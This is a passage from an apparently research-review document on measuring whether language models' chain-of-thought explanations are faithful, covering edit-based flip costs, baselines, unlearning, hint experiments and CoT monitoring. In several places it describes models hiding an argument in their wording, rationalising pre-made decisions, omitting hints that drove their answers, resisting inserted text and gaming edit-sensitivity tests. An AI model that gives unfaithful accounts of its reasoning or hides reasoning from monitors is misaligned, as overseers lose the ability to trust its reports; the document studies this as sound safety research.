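| Resisted | 24% | 25% |
| Followed it | 11% | 40% |

The correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08 across all models and types of insertion. The two also seem to depend on different features of the text. Having another model reword the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to flag it but had little consistent effect on resistance. Resistance depended mainly on whether the inserted text opposed the model's usual preference.

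The search can overestimate how many words must be edited to flip an answer if the scorer resists text it didn't write. Suppose edits of 1, 2 and 5 words would each flip the answer if the scorer treated them like its own text. If it disregards the first two because it detects that it didn't write them, the search reports a minimum of 5 words. Detection doesn't cause this error if the scorer still follows the text. Resistance without detection raises the reported minimum just as much, and we can't find it by asking the scorer whether it wrote the text.

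A model that picks indie games when given no reasoning may return to that answer, so resistance isn't always a measurement error. The question-only control helps us recognise these cases.

Models rarely mention that they didn't write a text unless someone asks. When Wang and colleagues had 14 models continue altered conversations without asking about the changes, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 remarked on them. Detection depended heavily on how they asked, and with their strongest prompting Opus 4.5 flagged 95 percent of the altered reasoning. Warning models beforehand raised both detection and resistance, but it also made them flag more unaltered text. We should therefore ask about authorship only after scoring, in a separate run.

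Models sometimes detect inserted text from cues unrelated to the writing. In one experiment, the software had added hidden formatting tags to the inserted messages. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that the text was foreign, and removing them changed how often it flagged the messages. So we should inspect the exact input the scorer receives, including parts the interface doesn't display, since this takes little effort.

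Wang and colleagues reduced detection by having the inserted text imitate examples of the model's own responses. Matching the style this way when measuring a flip cost might require rewording a whole sentence to change one number, which would make the edit larger. It also probably won't remove resistance, since style had little effect on it.

Forcing an answer and scoring it immediately prevents the model from writing "wait, let me reconsider", but the model may still process its own text differently from text it didn't write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of models' next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. Models trained as assistants had 3 to 4 times lower entropy on text they had generated themselves than on other text. The difference was nearly absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and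 grew with size. Models used a separate internal mechanism to report explicitly that they hadn't written a text, so a scorer can react to such text even if it would never report it.

Foreign edits may also spread probability more evenly across the candidate answers, bringing the margin closer to zero. This would make the answer look easier to flip, whereas resistance makes it look harder. But G. and Lindsey measured entropy over whole passages, so we would have to test for this effect on forced answers before correcting for it.

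### The same step under different interventions

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger’s CoT*, show how much an edit can change the way a model uses a step. They had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers and gave 256 solutions the same layout. One of them contains

> 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546.

They changed a digit so that the second sum began "611 + 30 =" and checked whether the model continued with 641, which follows from the edited number, or with the original 541. For this step, it followed the edit only 21.1 percent of the time. The model may usually get this sum from somewhere other than the number written in the text.

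Kang and colleagues then controlled the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. They recorded these weights on 20 other, unedited addition problems and forced the model to use them while it processed the edited solutions. The model now followed the edit 73.3 percent of the time. To check that forcing the weights didn't cause this by itself, they repeated the test with weights from 20 edited problems. The model then followed the edit only 14.7 percent of the time.

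The step and the edit were the same in all three conditions. Most likely, the model normally uses the written number but draws on other parts of the text when the number looks wrong. So if an edit doesn't change the answer, the answer may still have depended on the words we changed. We can't treat 73.3 percent as the true figure either, because running a model with attention weights from other problems is also artificial.

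When the model could write freely after an edit, it usually repaired the error. In a sample of 60 continuations, it openly corrected the number in 44, reached the right answer without openly correcting it in 14, and carried the error through to the final answer in only 2.

The edit itself may make this more likely, because "611" contradicts the "511" just before it. We could change both numbers so that the two sums at least agree. That means editing two words instead of one, and the model can still recalculate the first sum from the question. Forcing the attention weights avoids the larger edit, but requires an open-weight model and solutions with the same layout, which explanations in ordinary prose don't have. The model may also be able to do three-digit addition without written steps, so the shift could be smaller on harder problems.

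### Harmless changes that flip answers

Edits that preserve a text's meaning can also flip a model's answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a software tool that makes small changes to a text, such as adding typos or doubling spaces, without altering its meaning. The paper lists twelve cases from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, in which such a change flipped a model's answer from right to wrong. The models' answers came from forced decoding, with the answer options unchanged, and a separate model judged that both versions of each question had the same meaning.

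Tran chose these cases as examples, so we can't use them to estimate how often this happens. But Tran also reports the effect of swapping words that people often confuse, such as "their" and "there". Around fifty of each model's answers changed, but accuracy stayed about the same for every model because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The rewording experiment by Lanham and colleagues could have missed changes like these.

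All of these edits were to questions, so the twelve cases can't be used to estimate how often harmless edits to an explanation flip the answer. We can expect explanations to be less fragile, because a typo in an explanation leaves the question intact and the explanation may repeat the important facts. But forced answers near a tie are still unstable when the explanation is edited, because even a doubled space changes the tokens the model receives.

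We can't tell from the size of an edit whether a flip is harmless. In 313 pairs of texts, Tran found a rank correlation of −0.37 between edit distance and how often the judge rated the meaning as the same. Larger edits were somewhat more likely to change the meaning, but many large edits preserved it and some small ones didn't. The pairs came from only six original texts, so the exact figure may not hold more generally.

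### A paraphrase baseline

We can allow for this fragility by comparing each flip with the effect of harmless edits to the same explanation:

1. Search for the cheapest flip, and record its cost, the fall in the margin and the number of edits scored.
2. Have the same editor make an equal number of harmless edits of about the same cost.
3. Discard any that change the meaning.
4. Score the rest and record the largest fall in the margin.

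This largest fall is the baseline. If the flip lowers the margin by less than the baseline, a change of wording alone could have had the same effect, and the flip cost means little. Here are two invented results for explanations that put Tolby at 210 metres and Venn at 340:

| Edit | Margin before | Margin after | Fall | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 340 to 140 | 2.4 | −1.3 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| 340 to 330 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

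Both are one-word edits, and both pass a safety margin δ of 0.69. The first lowers the margin about four times as much as any harmless edit did, so the scorer is probably responding to the height. In the second, Venn is still higher than Tolby after the edit, and at least one harmless edit lowered the margin even more, so we shouldn't treat this flip as evidence that the answer depends on Venn's height.

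We need as many harmless edits as there are edits in the search, because the largest fall tends to grow as we try more edits. Using the same editor for both also helps with foreign text, because if the scorer reacts to the editor's style, it should do so in the harmless edits too. The baseline then already includes at least part of that effect.

The baseline roughly doubles the number of texts to score. Checking the meaning also takes work, since the judge found that even the word-level changes in Tran's tool preserved it only 74 percent of the time. If we can't check every edit by hand, we should check the ones that lowered the margin most, because those are the most likely to contain a change that an automatic judge missed. Some flips also have no close harmless equivalent. For example, writing "340 m" for "340 metres" keeps the meaning, but replacing 340 with a different number changes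 it.

Harmless edits never change the stated answer, so using them as a baseline won't show whether the scorer is just copying the answer line. We should remove that line before comparing.

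## Testing the measure where the truth is known

Controls such as the paraphrase baseline rule out some artefacts, but the measure might pass them all and still not track faithfulness. To test whether it does, we need explanations we already know are faithful or unfaithful. We can't get these from ordinary models, because nobody can directly observe how a model produced its answer. Researchers instead alter a model so that they know at least one fact its answer should depend on.

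### Causal Diagnosticity

Zaman and Srivastava built a test of this kind, which they call Causal Diagnosticity. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", it works as follows:

1. Make two altered versions of a language model. Give one the false fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other the false fact that she is a lawyer.
2. Write an explanation to match each version: "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer". Both lead to the answer "No".
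3. Take the researcher version of the model and apply the faithfulness measure to both explanations. The researcher explanation should get the higher score.
4. Repeat this for many questions and compute

diagnosticity = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / all pairs

A measure that assigns scores at random gets 0.5 on average.

In the main experiments, the model was altered only by stating the false fact in the prompt. The questions were fact checks like this one, analogies between cities and countries, counting problems, and StrategyQA questions, which require combining several facts. In one counting problem, the model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is 2, and it is still 2 for a model altered to class countertops as fruit and grapes as furniture.

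Four of the measures use the edits of Lanham and colleagues and measure faithfulness by how much the answer's score falls. For paraphrasing, a smaller fall counts as more faithful, because rewording shouldn't change the answer. Each cell below gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

| Measure | Fact checks | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83, 0.89 | 0.63, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.59 |
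| Early answering | 0.76, 0.84 | 0.57, 0.72 | 0.47, 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.61, 0.58 | 0.54, 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56, 0.53 | 0.43, 0.39 | 0.45, 0.53 |

The filler tokens measure, which replaces the explanation with dots, was the only one significantly better than chance for every kind of question and both models. Zaman and Srivastava also tested simulatability and CC-SHAP. Simulatability measures how much an explanation helps a smaller model predict the answer, and it stayed very close to 0.5. CC-SHAP compares the input words that influence the answer with those that influence the explanation, and its results varied widely.

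The table leaves out the analogies because the alterations often failed on them. An altered model should give the matching explanation a higher probability than the other one. The altered models did this for nearly all of the fact checks but for fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the false facts contradicted well-known ones about capital cities. Zaman and Srivastava call their analogy results unreliable.

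The lead of filler tokens is less impressive than it looks. With u for the matching explanation and v for the other, the measure ranks a pair correctly if

p(a | q, u) − p(a | q, dots) > p(a | q, v) − p(a | q, dots)

If the dots are the same on both sides, those terms cancel, and the ranking depends only on which explanation gives the answer the higher probability. In the original version, longer explanations get more dots, so the terms may differ slightly. But Zaman and Srivastava also tried replacing every explanation with the same short sequence, and the scores improved, except on the counting problems, where they stayed about the same. The measure may therefore do well mainly because a model gives an answer a higher probability when the explanation agrees with a fact in its prompt. That helps in this test, but it doesn't show whether the answer depended on the explanation.

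Adding mistakes comes closest of these measures to testing how much an explanation must be edited to flip the answer, and it did little better than chance. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that it suffers from noise and from mistakes that vary in their effect. Searching for the smallest edit that flips the answer would reduce the second problem, since it doesn't rely on a single mistake, but noise would affect it just as much.

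The test also covers only one kind of unfaithfulness, where the explanation cites a different fact from the one in the model. It assumes that the altered model uses the inserted fact. The researchers wrote the explanations themselves because the model's own explanations for the analogies and counting problems often left out the altered facts.

### Continuous and yes-or-no scores

Lanham and colleagues originally recorded whether an edit changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava compared this yes-or-no version of each measure with the continuous version, using Qwen2.5-7B. Each cell gives the yes-or-no score and then the continuous one.

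| Measure | Fact checks | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.50, 0.83 | 0.44, 0.63 | 0.50, 0.68 |
| Early answering | 0.50, 0.76 | 0.49, 0.57 | 0.49, 0.47 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49, 0.53 | 0.52, 0.61 | 0.49, 0.54 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.57, 0.56 | 0.53, 0.43 | 0.51, 0.45 |

The continuous version usually did better than the yes-or-no version, though not for paraphrasing. Most of the difference comes from ties in the yes-or-no scores. If replacing either of two explanations with dots leaves the answer at "No", the yes-or-no version gives both explanations the same score, even if one replacement changed the probability much more.

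How ties are scored can completely change the apparent result. In an earlier draft, Zaman and Srivastava gave no credit for a tie, and the yes-or-no version of filler tokens scored 0.008 on the fact checks. In the published version, where a tie counts as half, it scores 0.500. If the underlying answers were about the same, roughly 98 percent of the pairs were ties, so the measure could hardly ever distinguish the two explanations. The score of 0.008 alone would suggest that it nearly always ranked the wrong explanation higher.

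### How to enter the flip cost

The published test doesn't include the flip cost or any other measure based on the smallest edit. It could, since a measure qualifies if it accepts explanations that someone else wrote and gives each one its own score. We would proceed as follows:

1. Use the altered model as the frozen scorer, with the false fact in its prompt for every scoring.
2. Run the question-only control. The researcher version should answer "No" without any explanation.
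3. Search for the cheapest flip from "No" to "Yes" for both explanations, with the same edit rules, editors and number of candidates.
4. Compare the two flip costs, count ties as half, and average over all pairs.

Before running the test, we have to decide whether an explanation counts as more faithful when it takes less editing to flip the answer or when it takes more. If one choice gives a diagnosticity of 0.3, the other gives 0.7, so anyone who chooses after seeing the results can always report at least 0.5. The matching explanation agrees with the fact in the prompt, so it probably starts with a larger answer margin and takes more editing to flip. Suppose we choose less editing, because it means that the answer responds to small changes in the text. We could then rank the matching explanation as less faithful in most pairs, even if the amount of editing measures the effect of the text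 perfectly well.

Ties would also be common, because the two explanations differ in a single word and the same edit may flip both. Suppose the flip cost ranks 25 of 100 pairs correctly and 15 wrongly, and the other 60 are ties. Counting each tie as half correct, the diagnosticity is (25 + 30) / 100 = 0.55, although the ranking is correct in 62.5 percent of the 40 untied pairs. We could break many of the ties by comparing how far the margin falls at each budget. This adds some of the information that made the continuous measures better, but we should report it as a separate measure.

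### Removing a step from the weights

Everything so far edits the text that the model reads. If we delete "Refract means to bend light" from an explanation, the model still knows what "refract" means and can use that knowledge to answer. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore distinguish contextual faithfulness, which text edits can test, from parametric faithfulness, which concerns what is stored in the weights. To test the latter, they remove a step's content from the model itself:

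1. The model writes a chain of thought, which they split into sentences.
2. For one sentence, they train the model to give its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers a lower probability. At the same time they penalise changes to the model's predictions on sentences from other explanations.
3. They ask the altered model the original question, without any chain of thought.
4. They return to the original model and repeat this for the next sentence.

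If unlearning any sentence changes the answer, the explanation counts as faithful. The experiments used four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For comparison, Tutek and colleagues also had another model add a mistake to one step of the text. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the two methods changed the answer this often:

| Questions | Step unlearned | Mistake added |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 68.5% | 25.0% |
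| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 44.3% | 18.0% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| StrategyQA | 30.7% | 32.3% |
| Sports understanding | 29.3% | 30.0% |

Unlearning changed the answer more often in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Tutek and colleagues suggest that editing the text may make explanations look less faithful than they are.

They also checked whether unlearning damaged the model. On average, at least 94.8 percent of its answers to other questions from the same dataset stayed the same, and its accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. Answers changed more often when unlearning reduced a step's probability more (a correlation of 0.89), which the researchers took as a sign that the explanations were generally faithful. But stronger unlearning also changes the weights more, and this alone could change more answers.

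Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, tested that possibility. They repeated the experiment with two controls, unlearning either an irrelevant sentence of similar length or the real sentence with its words shuffled. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, averaged over four datasets, the answer changed this often:

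| Text unlearned | Answer changed |
|---|---|
| Real step | 36.3% |
| Shuffled step | 24.7% |
| Irrelevant sentence | 22.1% |

In one case, the model had to choose an object that refracts light and picked eyeglasses. Unlearning the step that called eyeglasses a great example changed its answer, which seems reasonable. Unlearning the sentence "It could take years or even decades for them to decompose naturally" also changed the answer, though that sentence seems unrelated to refraction.

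The number of attempts may explain why the rate was 22 percent even though Mitsuhashi and colleagues mostly found that over 95 percent of answers to other questions stayed the same under the controls. If unlearning an irrelevant sentence changes 5 percent of answers at random, and an explanation has five steps, the chance of at least one change is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 percent. Consistent with this, explanations with more steps had higher rates for the real steps and for both controls. A search for the smallest edit that flips an answer also finds accidental flips because it makes many attempts.

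Subtracting the rate for irrelevant sentences from the rate for real steps leaves 14.2 percentage points. This may be a little low, because some answers that a real step would have changed could also have changed by accident. If the two causes are independent, the real share p satisfies

1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.221) = 0.363

which gives p ≈ 0.18. Either way, roughly half or more of the original effect could be damage. Mitsuhashi and colleagues point out that the correction isn't exact, since some sentences may disturb the weights more than others and a model may be able to infer a sentence's meaning from its shuffled words. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the real steps and the controls was much smaller. They suggest that larger models have more alternative routes to an answer, but they haven't tested this.

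Even with these corrections, unlearning can't replace editing the text. Because the altered model answers without a chain of thought, Tutek and colleagues had to restrict the test to questions where the original model gave the same answer with and without one. This excludes the questions where writing out the reasoning changed the answer, which are the ones where the text matters most. Unlearning also requires access to the model's weights, while editing the text doesn't.

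### Whether the measures agree

Measures that capture faithfulness should mostly agree about which explanations are faithful. But in the table for Llama 3, StrategyQA and sports understanding have the lowest rates when a step is unlearned and the highest when a mistake is added to the text. Damage from unlearning may explain part of this, but the methods also test different things, so we shouldn't expect them to rank the tasks in the same order. Dhaini and colleagues compared two metrics on individual explanations and found opposite results about half the time.

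Revalor, Rehman and Pal (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?*, provide some more favourable evidence, though it is indirect. They wanted to know whether the similarity of 20 sampled explanations for a question predicts how faithful the reasoning is. To check that their result didn't depend on one definition of faithfulness, they used two:

- **Early answering:** they give the model more and more of an explanation. The score is higher if the model needs more of it to reach the correct answer.
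- **Counterfactual editing:** another model rewrites one intermediate step with a plausible but different claim, and the rest of the text stays fixed. The score is the share of steps where this changes the answer.

They then correlated each score with the similarity of the explanations, for three models and three datasets. These are four of the nine results:

| Questions and model | Early answering | Counterfactual editing |
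|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.28 | −0.32 |
| Graduate science, Phi-4 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| StrategyQA, Llama 3.1 8B | −0.21 | −0.10 |
| StrategyQA, Phi-4 | −0.07 | −0.23 |

In six of the nine cases, the two correlations differed by no more than 0.04. The largest differences were on StrategyQA.

This doesn't show that early answering and counterfactual editing agree with each other, because both correlations are with a third quantity. If two scores have correlations r and s with the same third score, their own correlation can be anywhere between

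rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)) and rs + √((1 − r²)(1 − s²))

For the medical questions, where r = −0.28 and s = −0.32, the correlation between the two measures could be anywhere from −0.82 to almost 1, so they could strongly disagree or agree almost perfectly. Correlating them directly across individual explanations would show how much they agree. It would also be the natural way to compare a flip cost with either of them.

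Another problem with Revalor and colleagues' early answering score is that it depends on the answer key. If a model never reaches the correct answer from any part of an explanation, the explanation gets the highest possible faithfulness score, even if the model had settled on its wrong answer before reading any of it. Comparing each partial answer with the model's own final answer would avoid this.

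### Training models to respond to edits

If a model's answers barely react to edits of its reasoning, one response is to train it until they do. Akter and colleagues used their learned editor for this. During training, the editor breaks the model's reasoning, and the model learns to minimise

task loss − λ × KL

where the task loss is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability, and KL is the divergence between the answer probabilities before and after the edit. The model therefore does better in training if it answers correctly and if broken reasoning changes its answer probabilities a lot.

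The result is the share of correctly answered questions where a logical edit changed the answer. The table compares ordinary training with the paper's training method, mainly using a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| Questions | Sensitivity to edits | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 22.4% → 85.1% | 81.3% → 80.5% |
| HotpotQA (combining two documents) | 25.1% → 84.6% | 78.1% → 77.2% |
| ProofWriter (logical deduction) | 19.8% → 82.3% | 76.8% → 76.1% |

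These are very large gains for a small loss of accuracy, but they come from a test that closely resembles the training. A model could get its answer from the question alone, then check the explanation for errors and change its answer if it found one. It would score 100 percent on this test and lose no accuracy, even though its explanations would have no effect on its answers in normal use.

Akter and colleagues took some precautions against such shortcuts. They used a learned editor rather than a fixed set of edits, which they consider easier to game and which gave a sensitivity of only 71.3 percent on GSM8K. They also tested types of edit that were not used in training, and sensitivity was between 64 and 76 percent. This makes it less likely that the model had memorised particular edits, but it doesn't rule out the imaginary model, which could also react to new kinds of error.

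One of their examples is better evidence that the trained model's answer follows from the edited reasoning. After an edit, the reasoning contained "20 + 8 = 12". Ordinary models still answered 12, while the trained model answered 28. A model that only detected errors could have switched to any other number, but 28 is the correct result of the edited sum. The example also shows a drawback of this training. The original answer was right, yet a model that detected the faulty sum and kept the answer 12 would count as insensitive. Someone who uses the model may prefer that it catch such errors.

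LIFT, the method of Swaroop and colleagues, instead trains on examples where replacing a step with an irrelevant fact made the original answer moderately less likely. The model learns from the text after the replaced step, so it isn't trained to write irrelevant facts. The next table compares the earlier GSM8K scores, for models trained only for accuracy, with those for models trained with LIFT. "Regenerate", "hold" and "cut" again refer to how the later text was treated.

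| Model | Regenerate | Hold | Cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.16 → 1.71 | 1.10 → 1.63 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50% → 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.58 → 1.33 | 0.43 → 0.75 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90% → 87% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.59 → 1.12 | 0.30 → 0.71 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90% → 90% |

Mistral-7B's accuracy appears to have fallen, although Swaroop and colleagues report no significant change in accuracy. Its confidence intervals, 45 to 55 percent before and 39 to 43 percent after, don't overlap. The largest relative gain they report, 1,722 percent on StrategyQA, starts from a score of only 0.03. The new score of 0.58 means that replacing a step makes the original answer only about 1.8 times less likely.

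LIFT uses the "regenerate" score to choose its training examples, so we would expect that score to rise even if the model had learned only to react to out-of-place facts. The "cut" score is more informative because it involves no inserted facts. It rose for all three models on all three test sets, which suggests that their answers came to depend more on the complete reasoning.

Training can also make a model's answer depend more on its reasoning by making the model worse at answering without it. We could check for this by running the question-only control before and after training. We could also test the model with an edit that is unlike any in the training data and implies a particular new answer, as in Xin's problems with the lettered boxes. Reacting to errors in general wouldn't be enough to pass this test, because the model would have to work out the new answer from the edited text.

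## What flip and keep costs imply about faithfulness

Even a flip cost that passes every control measures only how a scorer responds to text. Whether it is evidence about faithfulness depends on what faithfulness requires. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues) sets three requirements: the steps must be sound, the answer must causally depend on them, and they must state all the relevant causes of the answer. Soundness is debatable, since a model that reasons badly and reports its reasoning accurately would fail. An editing measurement tests only the second requirement, so judging an explanation faithful or unfaithful by its flip cost requires a further inference, and four such inferences are tempting.

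### "A small edit flips the answer, so the explanation is faithful"

Barez and colleagues support this inference by arguing that an assertion is irrelevant if we can replace it with its opposite and still get the same answer, and that a justification is worse the more freely we can alter it. An explanation does well by this standard if we can hardly change it without changing the answer.

There is also direct evidence that models sometimes compute what they write as they write it. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) gave models problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the models solved by writing one equation after another. For each token position and layer, they trained a probe to predict each variable's value from the model's internal activity. Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe predicted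 A correctly 18 percent of the time and B about 50 percent of the time. During the chain, probes predicted both correctly at least 97 percent of the time, first B and then A, a few tokens before each value appeared in the text. Across nine models, probe accuracy for the final answer was at most 26 percent before the chain and at least 93 percent during it.

Kudo and colleagues then copied internal activity from one problem into another. This could change the final answer if they copied it into the chain of thought, but not if they copied it into the question. So on these problems the written steps follow the computation. But the problems were single-digit sums, chosen so that the models would need the chain of thought, and worked examples showed the models exactly what to write.

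In other cases the text describes a different computation from the one the model performed. Barez and colleagues discuss research that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined something like a lookup table for approximate sums with a separate calculation, but when asked how it had found the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Suppose we put that description before the answer and change "carry the 1" to "carry the 0". If the scorer then answers 85 instead of 95, the flip cost is 1, but the description is still a false account of how the model added.

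A model can also settle on a decision before it writes anything. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would call a software tool, and the probe sometimes succeeded before the first token of reasoning. Pushing the internal activity towards the other decision changed the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark. In its reasoning, the model often rationalised the new decision instead of resisting it. This is consistent with the arithmetic results, because deciding whether to call a tool may not need several dependent steps. Datta and colleagues likewise found that forced answers almost never changed during tool choices.

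One could reply that even a decision made in advance may have to pass through the text to reach the answer, so the text is at least faithful to the last stage. Kudo and colleagues limit their conclusion to whether the answer depends on the chain, and leave open whether the chain depends on what the model had computed before it started writing. This use of "faithful" is reasonable as long as we state the limit. Barez and colleagues prefer to call such a chain causal, and say that a causal chain needn't be faithful.

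A forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, gives an extreme example. A text could read as an argument that the answer is A because of B, while its wording encodes a hidden argument that the answer is A because of C. The answer would then depend on the text, but not for the stated reason. If rewording the text without changing its meaning flipped the answer, that would be some evidence of a hidden message, but the flip could also come from the ordinary fragility that the paraphrase baseline measures.

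Even without a hidden message, we can learn little about the role of an explanation's facts from a small edit that flips the answer. Jeripity Venkata collected explanations for opposite answers that mostly contained the same reasoning but differed in what they finally credited for the answer. Editing that attribution might flip the answer without showing that any of the facts had affected it.

### "The answer survives a large edit, so the explanation is unfaithful"

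This inference is most convincing when the model has its answer early. On MMLU, whose questions mostly require recall, Boppana and colleagues could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer using probes and forced answers well before a second model could predict it from the written reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved at similar rates.

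Stopping the reasoning once the probe was confident saved up to 80 percent of the tokens on MMLU and 30 percent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. So on easy questions, removing most of the chain often leaves the answer unchanged. Boppana and colleagues call this reasoning performative, because it reads like deliberation and doesn't show that the model is already confident.

But text that the scorer doesn't need can still be true. The forum essay points out that on an easy question, the same internal reasoning may produce both the explanation and the answer. The explanation is then accurate, even though deleting it doesn't change the answer.

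Redundancy has the same effect. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model asked for √144 may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 = 144, run a calculation and match the problem to similar ones. If we delete "144 = 12 × 12" from the explanation, the model still answers 12. They take this as a sign that the model wasn't relying on the written step. But they also cite evidence that when researchers block one route inside a model, another can take over. The model may therefore have used the written step in the original run and reached 12 by another route after we deleted it.

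The forum essay also objects to edits that insert falsehoods. Its example is a machine that takes over someone's voice, makes them say that everyone in France speaks Italian, and gives back control just before they name the language of Paris. A sensible person would say "French", and the experimenter would record this as unfaithful. The objection is good against edits that contradict a fact the model has learned. It is weaker for questions the model can't answer by itself, and it doesn't apply to deletions, which add nothing false. It also doesn't resolve the concern raised by Boppana and colleagues, since a correct argument can still mislead us about when the model reached its answer.

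An explanation that doesn't lead to its own answer is better evidence of unfaithfulness than a keep edit, which shows only that this scorer could produce the same answer without the original text. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model calculated the longest side of a triangle as 16, then used the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Following the written steps would have given a different answer, so the 13 must have come from something outside the text.

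### Necessary steps and sufficient steps

A step is necessary if changing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the answer stays the same when every other step is removed. A flip edit that changes only one step is evidence that the step is necessary. A keep edit that deletes every other step shows that the remaining step is sufficient, provided the scorer gives a different answer when given only the question. If two steps are each sufficient, deleting either one leaves the answer unchanged, so neither is necessary.

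*Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) formalises sufficiency and necessity for reasoning steps, but defines them in terms of producing the correct answer. To study faithfulness, we would replace the correct answer with the model's own answer.

Necessity and sufficiency can differ greatly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that the steps DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote when judging the sentiment of short film-review excerpts scored 14 percent on necessity and 96 percent on sufficiency. The high sufficiency may mean that each step repeats the verdict, or that the model can judge the excerpt without any steps.

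Asking the model to explain why each step was necessary made it write about 18 steps instead of 12, but raised necessity only to 15 percent. Another prompt raised necessity from 12 to 21 percent, but accuracy fell from 95 to 76 percent. We therefore can't make a model depend on its steps just by having it claim that they matter.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) tested the reasons that eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave for their decisions. The models chose one of 13 financial advisors for a client described by 18 facts, and rated the risk of prompts from 1 to 5, where each prompt contained three or four risky passages of different kinds. They also ranked the three factors that had influenced them most.

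For each factor f, with y as the model's original decision, Pawar and colleagues computed

necessity(f) = share of trials where the decision differs from y after changing only f

sufficiency(f) = share of trials where the decision is still y after keeping f and removing the other factors

In the advisor task, the necessity test replaced a fact with the most different valid value, such as the opposite end of the income scale. The sufficiency test kept that fact and marked the other 17 as unknown. For the risky prompts, the necessity test deleted one passage, and the sufficiency test deleted all the others.

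| | Choosing an advisor | Rating a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of stated order with necessity | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Correlation of stated order with sufficiency | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Unlisted factor beat a listed one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Unlisted factor beat a listed one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The stated reasons were informative but often left out a factor with a larger measured effect. Close decisions may explain some of these omissions. If two advisors suit a client almost equally well, reversing any one of a dozen facts might change the choice, and a list of three reasons couldn't include them all. The prompts also contained far fewer factors to leave out.

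In the advisor task, Pawar and colleagues ranked the listed factors by necessity and by sufficiency, and the two rankings correlated at only 0.18 to 0.35, depending on the model. A stated reason can therefore pass one test and fail the other. Both tests edited the input rather than the explanation, so they measure whether changing the factors named in the explanation affects the decision, which a flip cost can't measure.

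### "The answer is sensitive to the explanation, so the explanation is complete"

This inference would work if everything that influenced the answer had to pass through the text and was named there. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) counts a chain as complete if the prompt adds little information about the answer once we know the chain. Barez and colleagues require a complete explanation to disclose the relevant causes. A chain can meet the first definition but not the second, because a cause can shape every sentence without being mentioned in any of them.

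Researchers usually test for undisclosed causes with hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a typical design, in which researchers pick a wrong option at random and add a hint that points to it, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes it or that an automated grader expects it. If the model switches to that option without mentioning the hint, researchers count its chain of thought as unfaithful. In earlier experiments that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

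Suppose a hint leads a model to write "Tolby lies at 340 metres. Venn lies at 210 metres." and answer Tolby. Changing 340 to 140 flips the answer, so the flip cost is 1, but the explanation doesn't mention the hint.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava measured this kind of influence. They separated a hint's effect on the probability of the hinted answer into two parts:

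direct effect = p(hinted question, original chain) − p(original question, original chain)

indirect effect = p(original question, hinted chain) − p(original question, original chain)

The hinted chain is the one the model wrote after seeing the hint. Using only chains that didn't mention the hint, they found that the professor hint had a clear indirect effect for all three small models on all three question sets, so it worked partly through the text. In several cases the indirect effect was about as large as the direct effect. If a hinted chain also states the hinted answer, some of the indirect effect may come from copying, as Garcia's experiments would suggest. Macar and colleagues found that the hint acted more gradually, biasing many small choices throughout the chain.

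In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested a possible defense of the inference, that omissions like these occur only when the model doesn't need its chain. They used medical records and ten possible thyroid conditions, and looked at cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it needed its chain to reach the answer.

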